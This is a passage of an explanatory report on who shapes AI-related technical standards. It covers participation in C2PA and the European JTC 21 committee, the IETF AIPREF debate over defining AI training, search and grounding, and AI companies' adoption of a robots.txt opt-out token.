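No human rights group, university, public authority or photographers' association sits on the steering committee, and the BBC is its only news organisation. All but four of its members have their headquarters in the US, and none comes from Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Some of the missing groups belong to the lower membership tiers. The C2PA membership page lists 37 general members, including the Associated Press, Bloomberg, the Japanese broadcaster NHK and the camera makers Canon, Leica and Nikon.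 WITNESS, which appears to be the only human rights organisation among them, has one of the 48 votes in the working groups (about 2%) and none on the steering committee. Agence France-Presse, the New York Times and the Photographic Society of America are contributors, with no vote in the working groups or on the committee. Apple and Anthropic are not in any of the three tiers.

C2PA often cites a much larger number. In February 2026 it wrote that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. These are users of the format, and most of them have no vote on it.

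### The IETF and W3C

AIPREF has no membership roll. Anyone can count the group's authors, chairs and speakers from its public records, but they would then have to link each person to an employer. A count of authors would also be a poor measure of corporate backing. The policy token's specification, for example, has one author but is backed by four large companies.

IETF Administration LLC's *IETF Community Survey 2023* (2023) asked people across the IETF about their region, age, gender, employment and sector, and about how they took part in mailing lists and meetings. But the survey predates AIPREF, whose subject has drawn in publishers and AI companies, so its averages might not describe the people who debate the definition of AI training.

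W3C has even less data on the people who do its technical work. In its *Diversity report 2024* (2024), W3C says it does not collect participants' data, to preserve their privacy, and so has no diversity figures for the many people active in its working groups, mailing lists and code repositories. It reports gender and geography only for its governing and management bodies. These include the two boards that together hear Formal Objections, but not the groups that write the specifications or the community group that produced the TDMRep opt-out.

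## Interviews with people inside the committees

JTC 21 meets in private, so most accounts of its meetings come from members who agreed to talk to researchers. In three interview studies of European AI standards, people from outside the largest companies say the process favours those companies, though some of these interviewees had seen far more of it than others.

### Who the researchers talked to

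The oldest study is *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which interviewed seven people in spring 2022. Three represented consumers or trade unions, and the others came from Huawei, Ernst & Young, the technology firm Dragonfly and the University of Bath. The interviewers asked how JTC 21 would handle legal phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" and what kept civil society groups out. Interviewees blamed the time the work takes, procedures that outsiders struggle to see or follow, and the dominance of industry. They also said that many groups had little interest. ANEC's representative once asked a coalition of fifteen AI policy organisations how to reword the Act's vaguer requirements, but got no feedback.

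JTC 21 had barely started work in 2022, so the paper's most striking stories come from other standards. In one, ANEC produced evidence from burns hospitals that the usual surface temperatures of household appliances were unsafe, but industry representatives still preferred to write those temperatures into the standard. The paper found no sign that JTC 21 was doing the same. The Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab funded the research, so a bias against industry seems unlikely.

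For *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, Gornet (2025) and a colleague, Hélène Herman, interviewed 16 JTC 21 experts between April and October 2024. Gornet had also joined the French national standards body and attended meetings of the working group that drafts the AI trustworthiness framework, which she describes as the main standard for complying with the AI Act. The interviews lasted from half an hour to three hours and covered how people had come to standards work, what frustrated them and what they would change. Experts from large companies did the work in paid time and often had a team of colleagues. Academics and civil society experts were more isolated, struggled to find time and money, and were often frustrated.

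Smaller companies make similar complaints. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that build AI, with between 5 and 4,000 employees, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. The interviews dealt mainly with what the coming standards would cost and how long companies would need to apply them. Only a small fraction of the interviewees actively helped write standards. Most of the small and medium-sized ones said they were involved rarely or irregularly because they lacked staff and knowledge, and several interviewees called the discussions "one-sided".

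People who rarely attend meetings are weak sources on what happens in them, and the study does not give the number of interviewees who made each complaint. It also comes from groups with an interest in policy. OECD's *Making digital regulation work* credits it to the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute. Kilian sits on the association's board and runs a company that tests AI systems, and Jäck works for the institute. The study recommends public funding to help small firms join the committees. Its best evidence is the companies' accounts of their own participation, which show that most were absent.

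### How staff and money turn into wording

A newcomer who wants to change a clause first has to learn the procedure. Gornet's interviewees described an online platform with hundreds of barely sorted documents, and colleagues who call drafts by number and groups by acronym. CEN-CENELEC's voting rules are so complicated that it built a tool to calculate the results. Some rules are unwritten. One expert always cited sources in proposals until a colleague warned that opponents would search the sources for anything unclear and use it to discredit the text. The head of a small company received hundreds of comments on grammar, typos and house style from a veteran of international standards work. Full-time standards staff learn all this on the job, and *Generative AI and international standardization* notes that this makes it easier for them to advance their employer's agenda.

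The newcomer also has to be in the right meeting, and working groups sometimes meet at the same time. Much of JTC 21's subject matter overlaps with the work of an international committee, ISO/IEC SC 42, whose standards it can adopt. An academic told Gornet that the two committees' meetings could take 11 hours a week, and that some were late at night because the international secretariat is in the United States. Some experts admitted to following two meetings at once on two computers. A company with a team can send someone to each. The head of the small company spent 300 hours a year on a single working group. A charity that set aside half a day a week would have about 208 hours a year, almost a third less.

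Opponents can stop a proposal by objecting, because consensus requires that nobody maintains strong, reasoned opposition. The academic described presenting a proposal and seeing seven hands go up within ten seconds. The objectors represented different countries but, according to the academic, worked for the same company under the same team leader. A consumer representative and another expert reported similar behaviour. Seven colleagues may share a genuine technical concern, but a committee organised by country will tend to read their objections as seven national views. A university with one expert can't create that impression.

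Comments can also wear people out. In busy groups, an editor may receive dozens a week, and each needs an answer. One expert said that a participant who dislikes a sentence can spend three hours on a paragraph, and nobody has the right to tell them to stop. A company pays its employee for those hours, but a volunteer gives up an afternoon and may not come back. Computer scientists seem especially likely to leave, since many joined to discuss technology and end up arguing about wording.

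Slow progress favours members who can keep attending. One interviewee said that two paragraphs proposing the trustworthiness framework took two years to write. Experts who miss a few meetings lose track of the argument, and experts interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute said that members had to attend nearly every meeting to be taken seriously. Some of ANEC's national counterparts lost their good standing in national committees through absence, and the committees then disregarded their contributions. Latecomers also cause trouble by reopening questions that the group has already settled.

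Who can stay on a committee often depends on money. Academics rely on travel grants, and the best known come from StandICT, an EU-funded programme. Kilian and colleagues put its funding at €2.925 million over nine calls in two years, an average of €325,000 a call for all digital standards, not only AI. Experts have to reapply each time, and some well-established ones have been unsuccessful. An expert who loses a grant may have to miss the in-person plenaries. The head of the small company said members settle most positions there in informal conversations before the formal session. Standards work also does little for researchers whose universities count publications, because standards do not name their authors. Some academics thought they were putting their careers at risk by doing it.

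Together, these advantages let a company with ten people learn the procedure, cover every meeting, answer every comment and replace anyone who leaves, all within the rules. An academic working alone has to choose among those tasks.

### What has changed since 2022

Civil society is now better represented in JTC 21. When the Ada Lovelace Institute did its interviews, the only organisation interviewees could name that took part through a liaison agreement was ForHumanity, an AI auditing group. Equality bodies and a children's rights group have since attended plenaries. The European Commission (2025) has offered grants for recruiting outside experts from societal organisations, universities and small firms, and has asked national authorities to take part directly.

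The trade unions' inclusiveness newsletter addresses the complaint about opacity. By May 2024, ETUC was sending it directly to more than 70 people, and one of JTC 21's working groups had posted the second issue on its page. The newsletter covers only standards where ETUC expects societal groups to take part, and it describes many others as purely technical and difficult to understand. Better funding would probably not bring many trade unionists into the groups working on those standards.

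One of Gornet's interviewees said the workload had increased since the Commission's formal request for standards, and others reported working well beyond their official hours. Adam Leon Smith, one of the seven people the institute interviewed, later described heated debates about working methods and participation rules. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, he attributes them to a tension between meeting the AI Act's deadline and getting the standards right. The decision to hand delayed drafts to a small group is part of the same dispute.

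### The case for industry, and for smaller players

Industry experts told Gornet that their companies bring knowledge nobody else has. One called industry the driving force behind standards because it supplies the innovation and the staff. Some people outside the largest companies agreed, including the head of the small company, who also accused multinationals of manipulating national delegations but conceded that they know the procedures and get things done. A standard for logging what an AI system does, for example, needs advice from people who have run such systems at scale, and many of them work for the companies that critics want to restrain.

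Some smaller participants have done well. The same company head said that learning a subject early had given the small firm more power relative to large groups, which could now ask it for help with complying. Alliances also change from issue to issue. Civil society experts team up with academics and small firms, and Chinese companies have joined academics to block American proposals. Large companies have lost important arguments too. One interviewee recalled that industry first opposed the trustworthiness framework, and that the Commission's support helped the framework go ahead.

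Many European companies could afford to take part but choose not to. Two of Gornet's interviewees complained that large European firms see no return within a quarter or a year, even when they invest heavily in the technology a standard will cover. So European firms are absent only partly because the process shuts them out. Lack of staff is a more convincing explanation for a start-up with ten employees.

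The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees gave examples of civil society changing the committees' work. David Filip of Huawei, who led an international working group on trustworthy AI, said that ETUC's expert had shaped the group's agenda and contributed to its roadmap. At the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, members without computing backgrounds prompted a group drafting a standard on algorithmic bias to add annexes on cultural differences and on the law in different jurisdictions. Both examples come from industry experts, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate civil society's influence, but neither concerns a JTC 21 text.

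The direct effect on wording was often tiny. ETUC commented on a 60-page standard and found its suggestions in one footnote. ANEC contributed to another for six years and changed one line. Filip remarked that even industry experts are lucky if their contributions survive in one to three lines, because committees edit so heavily. Counting surviving lines would therefore understate everyone's influence, and it would miss the most effective kind of objection, which keeps a requirement out of the standard and so leaves no line to count.

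Critics in the thesis say that large companies push for standards too vague to constrain them. The interviews support that only in part. Some civil society experts also preferred that standards require companies to document their choices rather than meet thresholds. A professor and a trade union expert told the Ada Lovelace Institute that lawmakers should decide how much risk to fundamental rights is acceptable. Those who wanted more technical detail were mostly academic computer scientists. If a standard on bias ends up without a numerical limit, the reason may be corporate pressure or engineers' reluctance to make a political decision.

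### Whether the accounts agree

Gornet and Herman (2024), in *A peek into European standards making for AI*, report broad agreement among their 16 interviewees that the procedures are hard to understand, that the committee has too few experts and that the work is highly diplomatic. All 16 mentioned industry's strong presence, but they disagreed about whether it does harm. Newcomers blamed the procedures for many of their difficulties, while long-standing industry experts blamed people who do not follow them. Only one interviewee, who worked for one of the largest technology companies, would have changed nothing.

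The most persuasive testimony goes against the speaker's own interest, which makes it harder to dismiss than criticism from campaigners alone. An expert from another of these companies told Gornet, "When you are doing standardisation, you are doing lobbying." The same expert criticised the hiring of consultants who do not reveal their clients.

Agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because they draw on a very small group of people. The academic estimated that about fifteen people were really active across all of JTC 21's working groups. Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people, so it and Gornet may well have heard some of the same stories from the same people. Ten of Gornet's 16 interviewees took part through the French national body, whose delegation is unusually large and varied. Refusals are a bigger problem for the Ada Lovelace Institute's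 study than for Gornet's, because most of the experts the institute could identify turned it down, while only one person refused Gornet. But Gornet thought that many of her interviewees were using the conversation to promote their positions, and she heard conflicting versions of the same events.

Confidentiality makes those conflicts hard to resolve. Gornet protected her interviewees' identities and chose not to name the companies they accused, so readers cannot ask the employer of the seven objectors for its side. CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct also bars members from revealing another participant's affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. Some members proposed recording at least the plenary sessions, but according to the academic, JTC 21 rejected the idea by consensus.

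## Meeting records from the IETF's work on AI preferences

AIPREF publishes its drafts, minutes, mailing list and list of disputed issues online, whereas JTC 21 debates in private. Anyone can therefore compare what an AIPREF participant asked for with what the next draft contained. The latest draft of the vocabulary, from September 2026, includes some of what publishers wanted and some of what AI companies wanted. Some participants wanted the text to list good reasons for ignoring a preference, such as research or accessibility, but they did not persuade the group.

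### From the workshop to the London draft

The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which considers the internet's long-term technical direction, held a workshop in Washington in 2024. The IAB said it aimed to explore practical ways of opting out of AI crawling. The working group's chairs recalled in the IETF's *Progress on AI Preferences* (2025) that publishers and AI companies had very different interests, but both wanted a clearer way to communicate preferences.

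The IETF approved AIPREF's charter on 7 January 2025, with Mark Nottingham and Suresh Krishnan as chairs, and gave the group until the end of August to finish. The charter covers preferences about AI "development, deployment, and use", so the group could address more than training. The vocabulary started from a proposal by Open Future, the policy organisation where one of the editors, Paul Keller, works. The other editor, Martin Thomson, works for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Neither works for a publisher or one of the largest AI companies.

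By June 2025, the group was arguing about an umbrella category that would let a site refuse every kind of automated processing at once. Keller wanted it to be broadly equivalent to text and data mining in EU law. According to the IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2025), he thought European rightsholders might otherwise turn to a different vocabulary. The group also disagreed about inference, which is the stage when a trained model produces answers and includes grounding. Farzaneh worried about how an inference category would affect people who use AI tools. Thomson pointed out that the category could overlap with search, which uses AI at several steps.

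A design team spent two days in London in July trying to settle both questions. Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) describes a disagreement over the inference category. Supporters said that publishers wanted to control how AI systems use their articles and that new business models would depend on it. Opponents said the category was so broad that it could interfere with users' legal rights, including rights to accessible formats, if a later law made voluntary preferences binding. Neither side persuaded the other, and the editors kept the category but renamed it AI Use.

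The July draft of *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) defined AI Use as feeding an asset (a digital file, such as an article) into a trained model while the model is operating. Search meant using assets in an application that directs users to where the assets came from. AI Training covered all machine learning, and a narrower category within it covered generative models, which produce text, images and other content. Automated Processing contained all the other categories.

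Most of the discussion at the Madrid session on 21 July was about AI Use. It continued on the mailing list, where several participants wanted to limit the vocabulary to training. The chairs replied that the charter also covered use, but on 8 August they told the editors to remove AI Use for now because they found it hard to see a path to consensus. Open Future thought the removal made sense, even though the draft had started from its own proposal. It agreed that the category could give publishers more control than copyright does, but thought opponents exaggerated the legal danger, because the EU's Code of Practice applies its robots.txt commitment only to training.

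### The failed last call

The chairs began a two-week last call on 5 September 2025. Four days later, participant Eric Rescorla objected that the draft's categories depended too much on how AI systems currently work. He imagined an AI company that trains its model on a small part of the web and has the model look up everything else when answering questions. The model would still use publishers' articles in its answers, but under the draft most of this use would not count as training. Rescorla wanted categories based on what a system does with content, such as helping a reader find an article or producing a substitute for it. Nottingham (2025) turned his message into eight issues for the group to resolve.

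On the last day, Chris Needham of the BBC objected for partly different reasons. Needham (2025) wrote that publishers needed a category for grounding, which the vocabulary lacked, and that this need had already come up at the Washington workshop. He also thought publishers would all have to allow the Search category, because none of them can risk disappearing from ordinary search results. A search engine might then argue that an AI-written answer with links also directs users to the source. The draft excluded summaries, but Needham did not think this solved the problem, because search engines now produce summaries themselves.

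Only seven people, including Nottingham, appear in the archived email thread, although others filed objections in the issue list. In the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), the chairs' explanation for the failure closely resembles Rescorla's argument. They wrote that AI is a technique, so refusing its use is a bit like telling programmers not to use Python, and that publishers could more usefully say what purposes their content may serve. On 23 September the IETF moved the group's deadline from August 2025 to August 2026.

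### Zürich and Montreal

At a meeting in Zürich that began on 30 September, participants tried basing the categories on what users see. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2026) attributes the idea to participants from AI developers that also run search engines. It gives no names, but Google and Microsoft fit the description. A new category, AI Output, would cover using an asset to generate output for an AI system's users or for other software. Search would be a special case in which the output had to link to the source and could show only verbatim excerpts. This would let publishers refuse AI answers while staying in search results. It would also let AI companies use articles internally, as long as no output reached anyone outside the company.

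Representatives of a search company then confirmed that ordinary search currently depends heavily on training models on indexed pages. A publisher that allowed search but refused training might therefore disappear from the results. During the meeting, a small group redrafted the categories so that permission for search included any training that search needed. This is the clearest case in the record of a company's technical knowledge changing the text, and the latest draft keeps the change with tighter conditions. Publishers had no easy way to check the company's claim about search, since outsiders cannot inspect a search engine's ranking system. The group could not agree on a name for the category and used "Lederhosen" as a placeholder.

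Participants criticized several parts of the Zürich proposal in Montreal that November, according to the IETF's minutes. Bradley Silver, who writes to the list from an address at the media company Advance, objected to including training in the search category because publishers would be agreeing to it without knowing how much training search requires. Erin Simon, who writes from a Google address, objected to extending AI Output to software clients because the category would then cover internal workings it was meant to exclude. A participant named Nate, who runs a small travel blog, liked the rule about verbatim excerpts. He thought a link alone was poor compensation, since no user would click through 91 sources. Many participants wanted Search to be a separate category, and Thomson agreed immediately.

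Two days later, Lila Bailey and Meredith Jacob raised concerns about the umbrella category. They feared that a refusal of all automated processing would also cover screen readers, captioning and other tools that disabled people rely on. Silver said that someone else would define such a category for policymakers if AIPREF did not. The group reached no consensus, and the IETF's *Session Summary* (2025) describes it as "back to square one". The chairs expected to remove both Automated Processing and AI Output.

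Evidence about that second debate is weak. For some speakers, the official minutes give only a name, so the details come from the session summary. That summary is labeled as AI-generated and possibly inaccurate, and it gives Erin Simon's name as "Aaron".

### The pared-back drafts

According to the IETF (2026), by March 2026 the chairs were aiming for a "Minimum Viable Product" and had left out many of the disputed terms. Nottingham complained that the group made progress at its interim meetings but little between them. At one of those meetings, recorded in the IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2026), Nate said the missing rule on grounding was the central issue, and Needham agreed. Thomson asked for written proposals at least a week before the next meeting.

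That meeting ran for three days in April in Toronto. Participants had to choose between a definition of training limited to generative models and a broader one covering AI models in general. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) attributes the main worry about the narrow version to a participant who goes by Timid Robot, who warned that a company could train a model for some other purpose and later use it to generate content. Silver and another participant, Andrew Sullivan, worried that a broad version would also cover harmless tools, such as spam filters. In a poll of the room, participants strongly favoured the broad definition as a starting point.

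Since then, the drafts have moved away from the option that won the poll. Keller and Thomson's April draft covered only models that can generate content. Their August draft covered only models that somebody uses to generate content. The September draft also excludes training a model for exclusively non-generative tasks, even if the model could do more. It partly addresses Timid Robot's concern by treating a model as generative if somebody makes it available for generating content, whatever its original purpose.

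The search definition drew on two rival proposals. Simon's version let a search engine process pages with AI models used only for search, but excluded AI summaries. Participants preferred to start from a version by Leah Romm that Needham had refined. The April draft includes two things publishers wanted, the link requirement and the ban on summaries. It also lets a search engine train models on a publisher's pages if it uses those models only for search. In another poll, 75% favoured dropping the word "verbatim" so that a search engine could translate an excerpt or read it aloud.

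Over the same period the editors removed the text on exceptions. The August 2025 draft gave examples of organisations that might reasonably ignore a preference, such as a university supporting research or a heritage body preserving web pages. During the last call, Rescorla and Needham both asked for the list to be removed. Rescorla thought that naming some reasons would make others look less valid, and Needham thought policymakers should decide the question. In Toronto a participant named Lila argued that libraries and universities needed the examples because they tend to avoid legal risk. Another participant replied that writing exceptions went beyond the charter. The April draft kept one clause about the public interest, but a later draft, in August, removed it.

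Participants discussed grounding separately in Toronto. Silver and a participant named Nick cited data suggesting that crawling for AI answers was replacing search traffic, and that small publishers were losing many of their visitors. They also complained that errors in AI answers, such as "Frankenstein recipes", damage publishers' reputations. Meredith answered that controlling what people do with published information conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web. Four participants agreed to write a proposal. A participant from EDRLab, which works on digital reading, complained in a report that the group was spending its time on less important matters. Neither the April draft nor the August draft had a category for grounding.

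### AI Use returns

In Toronto, the group planned an online discussion in June of proposals for a use category. It held a further interim meeting on 26 August 2026. The draft of 19 August had no category for grounding, but the draft of 14 September did, so the new text probably came out of the August meeting. Comparing the drafts shows when the category was added, but not whose argument persuaded the group.

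| Draft | Training | Search | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | All machine learning, with a narrower category for generative models | Applications that direct users to the source | AI Use: any input to a trained model in operation |
| September 2025 (last call) | Almost unchanged | Only the parts that direct users to the source; no summaries | Only under the umbrella category |
| October 2025 | Training or fine-tuning a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model) | AI Output with a link and verbatim excerpts only | AI Output |
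| December 2025 | Foundation Model Production | A separate category | None |
| April 2026 | Producing or refining a model that can generate content | Main purpose is to send users to the source; a link and no summaries | None |
| August 2026 | Changing the parameters of a model used to generate content | Almost unchanged | None |
| September 2026 | Changing the parameters of a generative model | As before, and overrides the other categories | AI Use: input to a generative model that the user did not supply directly |

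The restored AI Use category is much narrower than the one the chairs removed. It applies only to generative models and excludes anything the user supplies directly. If a blind reader uploads an article and asks a chatbot to describe its charts, the publisher's preference on AI use does not apply. Under the July 2025 definition, the publisher could have stated a preference against this use. Publishers got their category back, and people who had opposed it on behalf of users got some of the limits they wanted.

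Needham's objection is a useful test of influence because it set out five main requests. A year later the draft meets all of them, at least in large part:

- The umbrella category has gone.
- AI Use covers grounding.
- Search excludes summaries and has clearer conditions.
- An unstated preference counts as "unknown", which nobody can read as indifference.
- The examples of acceptable reasons for ignoring a preference have gone.

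Other people also asked for these changes, so they can't be attributed to Needham's email alone. Rescorla criticised the umbrella category and the examples too, and several publishers wanted a rule on grounding. The editors have not adopted one of Needham's smallest suggestions, to replace the word "exemplary" with "example".

Rescorla's objection has had more mixed results. Keller and Thomson now write that the categories describe observable outcomes and are meant to avoid a system's internal details. But the AI Training category still depends on whether a company has changed a model's learned parameters, which outsiders usually cannot observe. The imaginary company in Rescorla's objection could still do most of its work outside that category. A publisher could refuse the company's lookups under AI Use, but only by stating that preference separately.

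### Three uses under two drafts

An AI company might fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular task) on a newspaper's report about a council vote. A search engine might show the report's headline and a short excerpt, and a chatbot might use the report to ground its answers.

| Use of the report | July 2025 draft | September 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a chatbot | Generative AI Training | AI Training |
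| Fine-tuning a spam filter | AI Training | No category |
| Showing a headline, excerpt and link in search results | Search | Search |
| Writing a summary above the search results | AI Use, and arguably Search | AI Use |
| Fetching the report to answer a question | AI Use | AI Use |
| Answering a question about a copy the reader uploaded | AI Use | No category |

Both drafts treat the newspaper's main concerns similarly, but it now has to state them differently. In July 2025 it could refuse Automated Processing once and then allow only Search. Now it has to refuse AI Training and AI Use separately, and its preference on uses nobody has thought of yet stays unknown. Between those two drafts, its options on grounding were worse. The last-call draft let it refuse grounding only by refusing all automated processing, and from December 2025 until September 2026 the drafts gave it no way to refuse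 grounding.

Some fine-tuning is harder to classify. A common method called LoRA leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small additional set. At the April meeting, participants agreed to avoid mentioning parameters, partly to close loopholes, and one suggested a note that LoRA counted as training. The September definition mentions parameters again and has no such note. LoRA probably still counts, because the added parameters become part of the working model, but a company could argue otherwise.

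For grounding, the group has also not decided whether a reader who pastes the report's web address into a chatbot, instead of uploading the text, has "directly provided" the report. The chatbot has to fetch the page in that case. If the group decides a link is enough, a company could fetch the page for that reader even though the newspaper has refused AI Use.

The newspaper also gives up some control over training when it allows Search. Search overrides the other categories, so a search engine may train a ranking model on the report even if the newspaper has refused AI Training. The search engine is not allowed to use that model to write summaries, but the newspaper would have trouble checking this because the vocabulary gives it no way to see which models a search company has trained or where the company uses them.

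### Who can delay, and who benefits

Rough consensus gives nobody a formal veto, but AIPREF's chairs had good reason to be cautious about overriding objectors. A voluntary standard is worth little if AI companies refuse to follow it or publishers prefer another vocabulary. A few determined people could therefore delay a text by making a reasonable case that one side would not accept it. Opponents of AI Use got it removed in August 2025, and a month later Needham objected to the last-call draft partly because it was missing.

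Delay helps companies that are content with the current arrangements. A company that fetches pages to answer questions can keep doing so while publishers have no shared way to signal an objection. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice also take on no new robots.txt commitment until the IETF publishes a new version of it. The companion draft, which would let sites put the vocabulary in robots.txt, had expired by July 2026. Companies that offer their own consent signals also gain, because some sites will adopt those signals while they wait. Publishers lose visits in the meantime, if the traffic data cited in Toronto is right.

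Who benefits from an objection doesn't show why someone raised it. The BBC had a lot to lose from a late standard, and Needham still objected to the September 2025 draft. That text might have forced the BBC to accept AI answers to stay in search results, and the Code could have given parts of it legal weight. The extra year produced a better draft for publishers. Much of the recorded opposition to broad categories came from people defending disabled readers, researchers and the open web, and AI companies may have benefited without having to object themselves.

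The minutes don't show how much the companies did outside the recorded sessions. A breakout group redrafted the categories in Zürich, and in Toronto at least five participants, including Simon and Silver, worked on the training definition over lunch. The minutes record the outcome of that lunch but not who conceded what. The official Madrid minutes in the IETF's *AI Preferences* label many speakers only "Q" or "R". The Toronto minutes contain obvious errors, such as "Issue 1902" for issue 192, so any single attribution in them needs some caution.

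Written proposals are better evidence of whether an objector wants a workable text. Needham offered replacement wording for several passages. Rescorla suggested a different approach but admitted he did not have a complete set of categories. Someone who objects at every meeting and never proposes an alternative would seem more likely to be stalling, though a volunteer with only half a day a week for the work might do the same.

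Publishers and AI companies can also act outside the group while it argues. In October 2026, about six weeks after the latest draft appeared, four AI companies announced the policy token without needing AIPREF's consensus.

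## Deployment of consent signals by the largest AI companies

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each published a blog post on 30 October 2026 promising to honour the policy token. Anthropic's commitment came instead in an email that Kevin Kelley, the specification's author, sent to AIPREF's mailing list that afternoon. According to Rijo, Kelley wrote that Anthropic "has already started implementing support for this draft" but gave no launch date. That may be why *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) counts only three companies. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that by 10 November Anthropic was saying it had begun rolling out support.

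The companies gave nearly identical reasons. Until now, a website that wanted to refuse AI training had to find the name of each company's crawler, write a rule for it, and update the list as new crawlers appeared. The token lets a site write a single rule that covers every participating company.

### How the token works

Kelley's example has three lines:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
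Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line of this robots.txt group names a purpose, where it would normally name a crawler. The token's odd spelling uses only the letters, underscores and hyphens that RFC 9309 allows in a crawler's name, so existing software can read it as another crawler.

Under the token, the second line is a request to AI companies not to train on any page of the site, whereas in an ordinary group it would be a request to a crawler not to fetch any page. The companies may still fetch the pages, and a site that wants to prevent that has to write rules for individual crawlers or block them on its network.

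The third line makes an exception for the press kit. When two rules match the same page, the rule with the longer path applies. The page `/press-kit/logo.html` matches both `/`, which has one character, and `/press-kit/`, which has eleven, so the site permits training on it. Kelley treats "Allow" as a preference in favour of training, which is stronger than not objecting.

Older rules addressed to `*` don't carry over, because a `*` group normally covers every crawler but never matches the token. A newspaper that has for years asked all crawlers to stay out of its archive has therefore not used the token to state a preference about training. According to Sasson, Kelley acknowledges that no robots.txt file in use at the time stated a preference in this form.

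Alex Springer, technical lead at the publisher coalition SPUR, objects that the draft treats training as permitted unless a publisher opts out. Strictly, a site without a token group has stated no preference. But companies decide how to treat such sites, and those that train unless asked not to will train on them.

### How it differs from AIPREF's own method

AIPREF already had a way to put preferences in robots.txt. Gary Illyes of Google and Martin Thomson of Mozilla edit its attachment draft, whose latest version in the list *AI Preferences (aipref) Internet Drafts* dates from 28 October 2025. The blogger astral100 gives this example of the format:

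```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

The third line is a new kind of instruction. Google's current software ignores robots.txt lines it doesn't recognise, so the line has no effect until crawler operators update their programs. The token uses only existing kinds of line, which Cooper considers its main advantage because many crawlers already in use could read it. Companies still have to build systems that look up the token and keep the pages out of their training data, which probably explains why none could start immediately.

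The attachment draft can express more. A site can put several preferences on one line and address them to a particular crawler. It can also send the same preferences in an HTTP header, the technical information that accompanies each page or file, so a newspaper could attach a preference to a single photograph.

AIPREF adopted the attachment draft, which means that participants had rough consensus to pursue its approach. Kelley's draft has no such consensus and expires on 3 May 2027 unless he renews it. It takes its definition of AI training from AIPREF's vocabulary, so the group's unfinished work on that definition could still affect what the token means.

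### What each company promised

| Company | Start | What the token refuses | Separate control over grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Work has begun, no date | AI training | None announced with the token |
| Google | Early 2027 | Training of Gemini models, and grounding in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI | A setting in Search Console for AI features in Search |
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | AI training | A preference for each page |
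| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | "Foundational generative AI training" | Existing crawler rules |

OpenAI's wording could turn out to be narrower than the draft's. AIPREF's definition covers any change to a generative model's learned parameters, including fine-tuning. "Foundational" training might mean only the first and largest stage, in which case the company could still fine-tune a model on an article whose publisher had used the token. OpenAI has promised to explain the details when it implements the signal. It says its existing crawler controls will continue to apply, but Sasson found no rule for a site whose token and GPTBot entries conflict. (GPTBot is the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data.)

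If a site refuses training through the token, Google will treat it as having also blocked Google-Extended, unless the site has written its own rule for Google-Extended. That older token also covers Gemini grounding, so this default would block grounding for a travel blog that refuses training but wants Gemini to cite it. The blog could explicitly allow Google-Extended, as Sasson suggests, but Google documents no way to accept grounding through that setting while refusing training, so the blog might have to permit both.

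Microsoft lets publishers refuse AI training while still appearing in answers from Copilot, its assistant, or refuse both training and inclusion in answers. A third option, DisallowExtended, lets Microsoft's own products use a page for grounding but withholds it from Web IQ, the grounding service Microsoft sells to other businesses. Microsoft allows grounding by default and has a growing commercial interest in that default. On 17 November it opened Web IQ to all Azure cloud customers at lower prices, according to Microsoft's *What's new with Web IQ* (2026).

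### Microsoft withdraws an older refusal

Microsoft is also retiring the tags that many sites may be relying on now. NoArchive began as a request that search engines not show the public a stored copy of a page. Google dropped it in 2024, while Bing came to use it as an opt-out from Copilot and AI training, as Rijo (2026), in *Explaining noarchive*, describes. A related tag, NoCache, also works as an AI control at Bing. Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, and Sasson give the timetable:

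- On 15 December 2026, sites that still use either tag can start recording a temporary grounding preference in Bing Webmaster Tools.
- On 1 February 2027, Microsoft starts honouring the new preferences as it crawls.
- On 1 March 2027, the old tags stop counting as refusals of training or grounding.
- On 30 September 2027, the temporary preferences expire.

Abu-Fadel dates the end of the old tags to 1 February, probably by confusing it with the start of the new preferences.

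From 1 March, Microsoft will treat a page with only the old tag as open to grounding until it crawls the page again and finds a new preference, so publishers who do nothing will lose a refusal they had already made. Publishers who act too early could also lose theirs, because once Microsoft detects a new training or grounding preference anywhere on a site, it disregards the old tags on the whole site. If a newspaper has 10,000 articles marked NoArchive and adds the new grounding preference to one of them, the tags on the other 9,999 stop working.

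The policy token may trigger this switch, because it is one way to state Microsoft's new training preference. If so, a newspaper that adds two lines to robots.txt to refuse training could also open its archive to grounding in Copilot. To be safe, it should record the temporary preference in December and set the new grounding preference on every page before adding the token. A small newspaper without a technical department could easily miss this.

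### The newspaper's file

Suppose the newspaper that reported on the council vote wants to appear in search results but refuse both training and grounding. Under AIPREF's attachment draft, it could write:

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: search=y, train-ai=n, ai-use=n
```

The labels come from earlier AIPREF drafts, and the group could still change them. One of them, `ai-use`, appears in the overview *Preference Signals for AI Data Use*. The file covers all three wishes but can't express a condition, such as allowing grounding in return for payment. The larger problem is that none of the four companies promised in their October announcements to honour this format.

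With the policy token, the newspaper would write:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

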